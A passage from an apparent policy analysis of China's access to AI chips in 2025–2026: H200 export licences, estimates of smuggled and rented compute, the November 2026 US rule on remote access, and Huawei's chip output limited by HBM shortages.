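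Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, argued for selling on the grounds that controls should evolve with technology. According to Brookings, the administration also hoped that Chinese firms would come to depend on Nvidia instead of developing their own chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that critics object to selling chips about 18 months behind the best because American chips are so far ahead that even an old one beats anything China makes. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth.

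Beijing did not want China to depend on foreign chips either. By February it was reportedly approving some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they had bought none by mid-May. Brookings says this is partly because Chinese officials had seen Washington permit the H20, ban it and permit it again, and expected the same with the H200. If that is right, the policy changes of 2025 made the 2026 offer less attractive.

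### From first deliveries to the halt

China eased its refusal of H200s in July. Officials told companies that they could get permission for limited numbers of the chips to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. The first H200s then reached ByteDance and Tencent, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

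By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people cited by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile exceeds the roughly 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought from foreign suppliers since 2020. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

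Nvidia left Chinese data-centre computing sales out of its August forecast, but sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a separate H200 figure. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s. Most of the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong must fall outside the quarter's reported sales, because otherwise they would have sold for about $4,000 each. Probably tens of thousands of H200s had reached mainland users by November, plus small quantities through intermediaries.

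On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Possible explanations include American political pressure and weak demand from buyers who can't import more, with 600,000 chips already stuck at the border. The day before Kress spoke, the bureau had issued a rule against Chinese firms' remote use of restricted chips in other countries. At the end of the month the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) in the state-run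 Global Times.

Chinese developers themselves still seem to want the chips, judging by prices. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some of that premium reflects a shortage of compute, which Beijing's import policy was helping to cause by 2026.

### The workstation exemption

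The 2023 thresholds exempt chips with a TPP under 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The exemption protects sales of graphics cards for games and professional computers, but buyers can also use these cards for AI.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly to run models, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The cards cost about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in all. If the card relies on the exemption, it can have at most 0.3 times the H100's TPP, so 3 million cards would add up to at most 900,000 H100e. Nvidia cannot make nearly that many cards for them. One person familiar with the orders said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards on an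 order of 3 million.

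## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Nvidia and AMD report their legal sales to China, so analysts can count those chips fairly accurately. Two other sources of foreign computing power are much harder to measure. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China in breach of American law, and Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, which appeared to be legal until November 2026. The latest central estimates are that each source has supplied more than the roughly 460,000 H100e that China bought legally from foreign suppliers.

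### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or roughly what xAI had. A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and resold to a buyer in China, so the number diverted should match the number resold. Epoch AI estimated the two numbers separately and then combined them.

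Epoch AI bases its diversion estimate on twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, ranging from a student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

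Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about 25% of diverted computing power and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, though a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper limit. At a 25% detection rate, a central estimate of 530,000 H100e implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the detected chips actually reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10%, or about 160,000 if it were 80%.

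Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on its estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected. It expects investigators to find a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Two cases make up about 90% of the computing power on the list, so if large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, the undetected amount may be fairly small. But a single undetected scheme as large as the biggest known one would add about 140,000 H100e.

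Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20 and the Financial Times reported smuggled sales of over $1 billion. It also adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. The total is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

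Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to diversion. The resulting interval is narrower than either estimate's, and its lower end, 290,000, is higher than both of theirs. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but they may not be, since both estimates use some of the same cases and press reports. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

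### Other estimates and outside checks

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added its own simulation for 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
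|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | builds on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Through 2025 | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is more than the sum of the two years because it counted each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as an H100, although some were probably older A100s. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, measured in H100e, mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

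The rough agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. The estimates also change a lot as news comes out. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the computing power per dollar in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips, but the gap is large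 enough to make the lowest smuggling estimates less likely.

The newest industry figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or 1.4 kilowatts including the rest of the data centre. If the figure covers whole data centres, it would equal about 1.1 million H100s, and more H100e if many of the chips are Blackwells. The figure dates from November 2026, so it may include most of a year that Epoch AI's estimate does not.

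According to Berlinski's *The Serial Number*, Bloomberg found Chinese filings in which a Shanghai company offered a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a $14 million loan and gave the rack's serial number. Another company had pledged a Blackwell system in the same data centre a year earlier. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from a Chinese bank.

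Prices suggest that smuggling falls well short of demand. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Capping the supply of an input should raise its price, and a premium this large means that the controls were still a serious constraint.

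Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their number suggests. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far too few for a frontier training run. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that engineers outside the company may be unable to keep them running.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Department of Justice indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive, alleging that they had diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

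Prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. At the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also say that "most" of the servers ordered through the scheme went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that the true value that reached China was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate. The evidence is more certain in a much smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, where the facts agreed in a plea deal indicate that 1,776 H100s reached China.

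The suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, sent chips to China is based on a gap in its inventory. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg, but when Nvidia catalogued its servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so would amount to 111,000 H100e, because most were Blackwells. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's range for this case goes down to zero.

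The Commerce and Justice departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, whose reported purchases from Nvidia total at least $7.5 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. On 24 November 2026 the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told data centre operators not to host or serve them, The Straits Times reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

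### Renting computing power abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could rent one in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described these arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. According to Tom's Hardware, ByteDance arranged to use a planned cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which would cost about $2.5 billion and belong to the cloud company Aolani. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that cluster would provide about 90,000 H100e.

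ChinaTalk's first estimate of rented capacity, from April 2026, has a median of 1.026 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was more than it found for any other source of Chinese computing power. A few of the inputs are firm, such as the chip counts that some operators have confirmed. Others are guesses:

- the size of the large clusters in Southeast Asia, above all one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor;
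- the amount that Chinese firms rent in American, European and other Asian data centres, which ChinaTalk inferred from tenders and press reports;
- a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered.

ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Even a documented deal can stay hidden for a long time. ByteDance's use of 2,304 B200s in Norway became public only through a loan agreement that the British cloud company Nscale attached to its share-offering documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

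King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the US computing power that China rents. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier laboratories use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions bring the amount available for rent to about 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and researchers have reported.

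King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit. That seems too low, because the lower limit is a sum of reported deals and leaves out any that went unreported. The upper limit is also unrealistic, since it would mean that Chinese firms had rented every available chip in the world. ChinaTalk's range is well within these limits.

Later estimates are also about a million. The Institute for Progress put rented capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the work. In November ChinaTalk estimated that rented clusters large enough for frontier work held about 1.2 million. It also counted about 700,000 H100e of new capacity from January to October at sites in Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. If that is right,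 the April figure was probably too high, unless much of it was in small clusters, which the November figure leaves out.

Chinese firms seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. A developer can train a model in one place and use it in another, so the distance from China matters little as long as the chips are close to each other. In April ChinaTalk argued that communication delays would probably prevent such runs, but Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. ChinaTalk has since changed its assessment and now counts rented clusters as a third of the computing power that China can use for the most advanced models.

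### The rule of November 2026

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule counts any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

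An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals 750 H100s, or about 300 B200s. An S&P analyst quoted in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (*中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*) put this at about one megawatt of power and expected the limit to cover most data centres. This is a tiny amount for training, since 750 H100s at 30% utilisation would need about 14 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit is low enough to also cover large services that run finished models.

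An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites. The rule adds up the chips across "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources and workloads through a network. If three linked sites each give a Chinese customer 400 H100s, the total is 1,200.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get one.

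Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them, and keep records. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the duty extends to customers of customers. A data centre may have a problem if it serves a firm from an allowed country and that firm is training models for a Chinese company.

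A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. The bureau considers these countries high-risk for diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month. The limit on serving Chinese customers has no such exemption for American operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

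The rule leaves two gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese firms have so far preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content without generating any. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs some of the largest such systems in the world. A company that matches ByteDance's description supplies 69% of the revenue of DayOne, the operator of the two biggest Johor sites. If the bureau accepts broad claims that rented chips serve only recommendations, much of the computing power in Johor could escape the rule.

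### Is the rule lawful, and will anyone enforce it?

The bureau used to say that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale says this leaves it unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule.

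The bureau's best defence is that the rule controls hardware according to its use, which American export law has long allowed. Before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment had argued that the bureau could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to licences for American chips. This argument seems strong for new shipments but is weaker for chips that an operator bought years ago without needing a licence and has not moved since.

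The bureau also claims that many past rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau says this always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it asks violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rented computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past deployments "contestable". Even if a court would reject the claim, the threat of penalties for old contracts gives operators a reason to drop Chinese customers now.

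Enforcement of the rule is in more doubt than the authority for it. In its announcement, the bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written. The bureau must still decide each licence application, and it has published no criteria for those involving rentals.

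Politics could also weaken enforcement. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned in early November amid revelations about his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company that investigators suspect of smuggling. The board has since reinstated him under pressure from President Trump, according to ChinaTalk, which is now unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

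ChinaTalk modelled how many months the rule would delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay. A delay of six months, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented computing power. ChinaTalk expects the gap between AI models to be narrower than the gap in computing power.

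Stopping rentals may also increase smuggling. Before the rule, Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, which encouraged more Chinese companies to rent instead of using other options, including smuggled chips. If renting becomes difficult too, buyers will presumably offer smugglers more money. The licences for the five countries are meant to limit this, but they will work only if the bureau can check where the chips are after delivery.

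### China's response and the first effects

China's Ministry of Commerce objected the day after the rule appeared. It accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and promised unspecified countermeasures if the restrictions continued, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The dispute came days before a meeting between the two countries' presidents, during a trade truce due to expire in January.

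Some of the effects preceded the rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia had told cloud companies that at least 51% of their new business must go to customers outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the bureau returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have roughly doubled the rented capacity that ChinaTalk counts.

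After the rule took effect, Dell and Supermicro told customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that shipments had stopped on Nvidia's instructions. One cloud executive complained that nobody had explained how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already started, according to *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü based on Financial Times reporting. Banks suspended a planned $500 million loan to Aolani for its ByteDance project.

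Other lenders slowed down too. Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but it reported no cancellations (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026). Analysts in Malaysia expect American cloud companies to take up more of the country's capacity (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*, 2026). If they do, the chips would keep running, but the compute gap would widen because American companies would gain computing power that the previous customers lost.

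Chinese companies had begun to look for capacity elsewhere. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, held talks about renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, more than 25 times the new limit. Moving out of Southeast Asia avoids the five-country licences but not the restriction on serving Chinese customers, which also applies in Europe.

Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia and may move up to half of it. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle on an amount.

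## Domestic chips and the memory shortage

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can move their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers only if those suppliers can make enough chips. American and allied rules keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, which limits how good its processors can be. The rules also ban sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, which limits how many of those processors Chinese firms can turn into working AI chips. In 2026 the memory ban has been the tighter limit.

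### Processors without EUV machines

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and no Chinese chipmaker can buy one. The US has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the machines out of China, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank. SMIC therefore makes its most advanced processors with DUV machines and repeated exposures. In a study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

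A designer can make up for low transistor density with a larger chip, but the share of chips without a defect falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the copies of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor work. With the same density of defects, the share for an 800-square-millimetre chip, close to the largest a factory can print, would be 0.7 raised to the power of 800/137, or 12%.

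This probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller dies (single pieces of silicon). Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the phone chip's defect rate, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. The smaller dies make the 950 slower at arithmetic than the 910C. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out this drop in Huawei's published plans and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

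Controls on chipmaking machines have limited the number of Chinese processors much less. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), notes that some older ASML machines can make 7-nanometre chips and can legally be sold to China. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or never, and Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The report's conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. In late 2022, ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* predicted that 7-nanometre production at scale would be impossible without American technology for perhaps a decade or more. SMIC reached that scale in about three years, though with foreign machines that it continued to buy.

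### Why memory became the bottleneck

An HBM stack is several layers of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, joined by thousands of vertical connections. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate production. The US announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between, according to Patel and colleagues, and China's total stockpile reached 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

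Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out around the end of 2025, just as SMIC became able to make more Ascend dies than Huawei could use. They forecast that Huawei could make about 300,000 chips in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, and over 5 million if it had memory for every die that SMIC's advanced lines could produce. In trade talks, Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials saw the same bottleneck. The 5 million figure is an upper limit, because HBM is scarce everywhere and Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for it even without the ban.

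China's hopes of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rest mainly on CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. In October 2026, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At a 25% yield, CXMT uses nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each usable stack. Its HBM3E samples also performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. On 25 November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers still could not make HBM in volume.

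CXMT has plenty of money. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and its gross margin on ordinary memory was about 85% in the first half of the year. These margins reduce its incentive to switch production lines to HBM, most of which it has to discard. Chinese chip designers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

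The ban on memory is stricter than the ban on the machines for making it. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it equipment for the vertical connections. Older stacking machines also work, but more slowly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If it succeeds, the shortage will ease within a few years even if Washington keeps the ban.

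### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and breaks the number down by source of memory. Its total comes to 880,000 H100e. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, which leaves roughly 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
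| Ascend 910C | HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about one chip for every four of Nvidia's, but its chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power in total, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. More than 40% of Huawei's total depends on foreign HBM, and the stockpile of it should run out during 2026. Chips with Chinese HBM amount to only about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

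The largest row in the table is for Huawei's 950PR, which avoids HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers from its speed and a photograph of the chip that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper kind found in phones. The 950PR reads its memory half as fast as the 910C does. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

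Several of the figures behind the estimate are weak. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. Its figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high, because CXMT was still only preparing limited HBM3E production in late October. But Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, according to the market research firm IDC, which is consistent with a total of 1.5 million if production speeds up in the second half.

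In the model, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands, and the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's, with Huawei making around 1 million H100e. The weakness of Huawei's processors, which comes from the ban on chipmaking machines, would then matter almost as much as the memory shortage.

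Much of this shift depends on how much memory Nvidia's unreleased Rubin Ultra chip will have. Early reports put it at a terabyte, but Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes because Nvidia is reportedly considering smaller amounts. If Nvidia went back to a terabyte, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Huawei would be less far behind.

Huawei plans to get round the limit on transistor density by stacking two layers of processor, which it calls LogicFolding. Its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, fits 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. American export rules do not cover most of the bonding machines this requires. Folding a large, hot AI chip is much harder, and Huawei does not plan to do so until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack layers in 2028, using a far denser process.

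### More optimistic forecasts

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is higher than most earlier ones. The Council on Foreign Relations had estimated 1 million Huawei chips in its central case and 2 million in an aggressive one. Patel and colleagues forecast 300,000, which was about right for chips with Chinese HBM. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei has now used it in half its chips.

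Huawei has also moved up the schedule for its next chip, the Ascend 960. The Council on Foreign Relations expected it at the end of 2027, but ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of remarks by Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, gives early 2027 for the first version. It should read memory at 9.6 terabytes per second, faster than Nvidia's B300, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Nvidia's Rubin chips reach 22 terabytes per second. Huawei has designed its own HBM with twice as many data lines as the newest industry standard, but it has not said who manufactures it.

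Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output in 2030 under the deliberately generous assumption that Chinese firms make 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Such a large increase would matter to a developer who wants to train one very large model, even though Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia.

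Making more processors may prove harder than Patel and colleagues assumed. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle than chip design. Patel and colleagues were considering Huawei's needs, and 15 designers need more capacity. Chips without HBM increase demand for that capacity, because they let designers use dies that would otherwise wait for memory. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and expects the supply of AI chips to stay tight through 2027, according to The Standard's *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (2026).

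### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies run finished models on Huawei chips at large scale, but training on them has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames immature software. Programmers control Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN software, which is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

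When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. The Ascend chips could have done pre-training, post-training or parts of both. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), needs the most computing power and requires all the chips to exchange updates constantly. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which separate groups of chips can do independently.

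According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an independent analysis, finds four Huawei chips per Blackwell a reasonable ratio for running models, but puts it at eight to ten for large-scale training. It concludes that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but finds no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

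The best evidence for pre-training comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. It announced in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and LongCat uses only about 48 billion of them for any one token. Cunningham applies a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token:

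6 × (48 × 10^9 parameters) × (35 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and points to the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates Meituan's training run took about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a much smaller run. The same chips at the same pace would need about 11 months for 10^26 FLOP and four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

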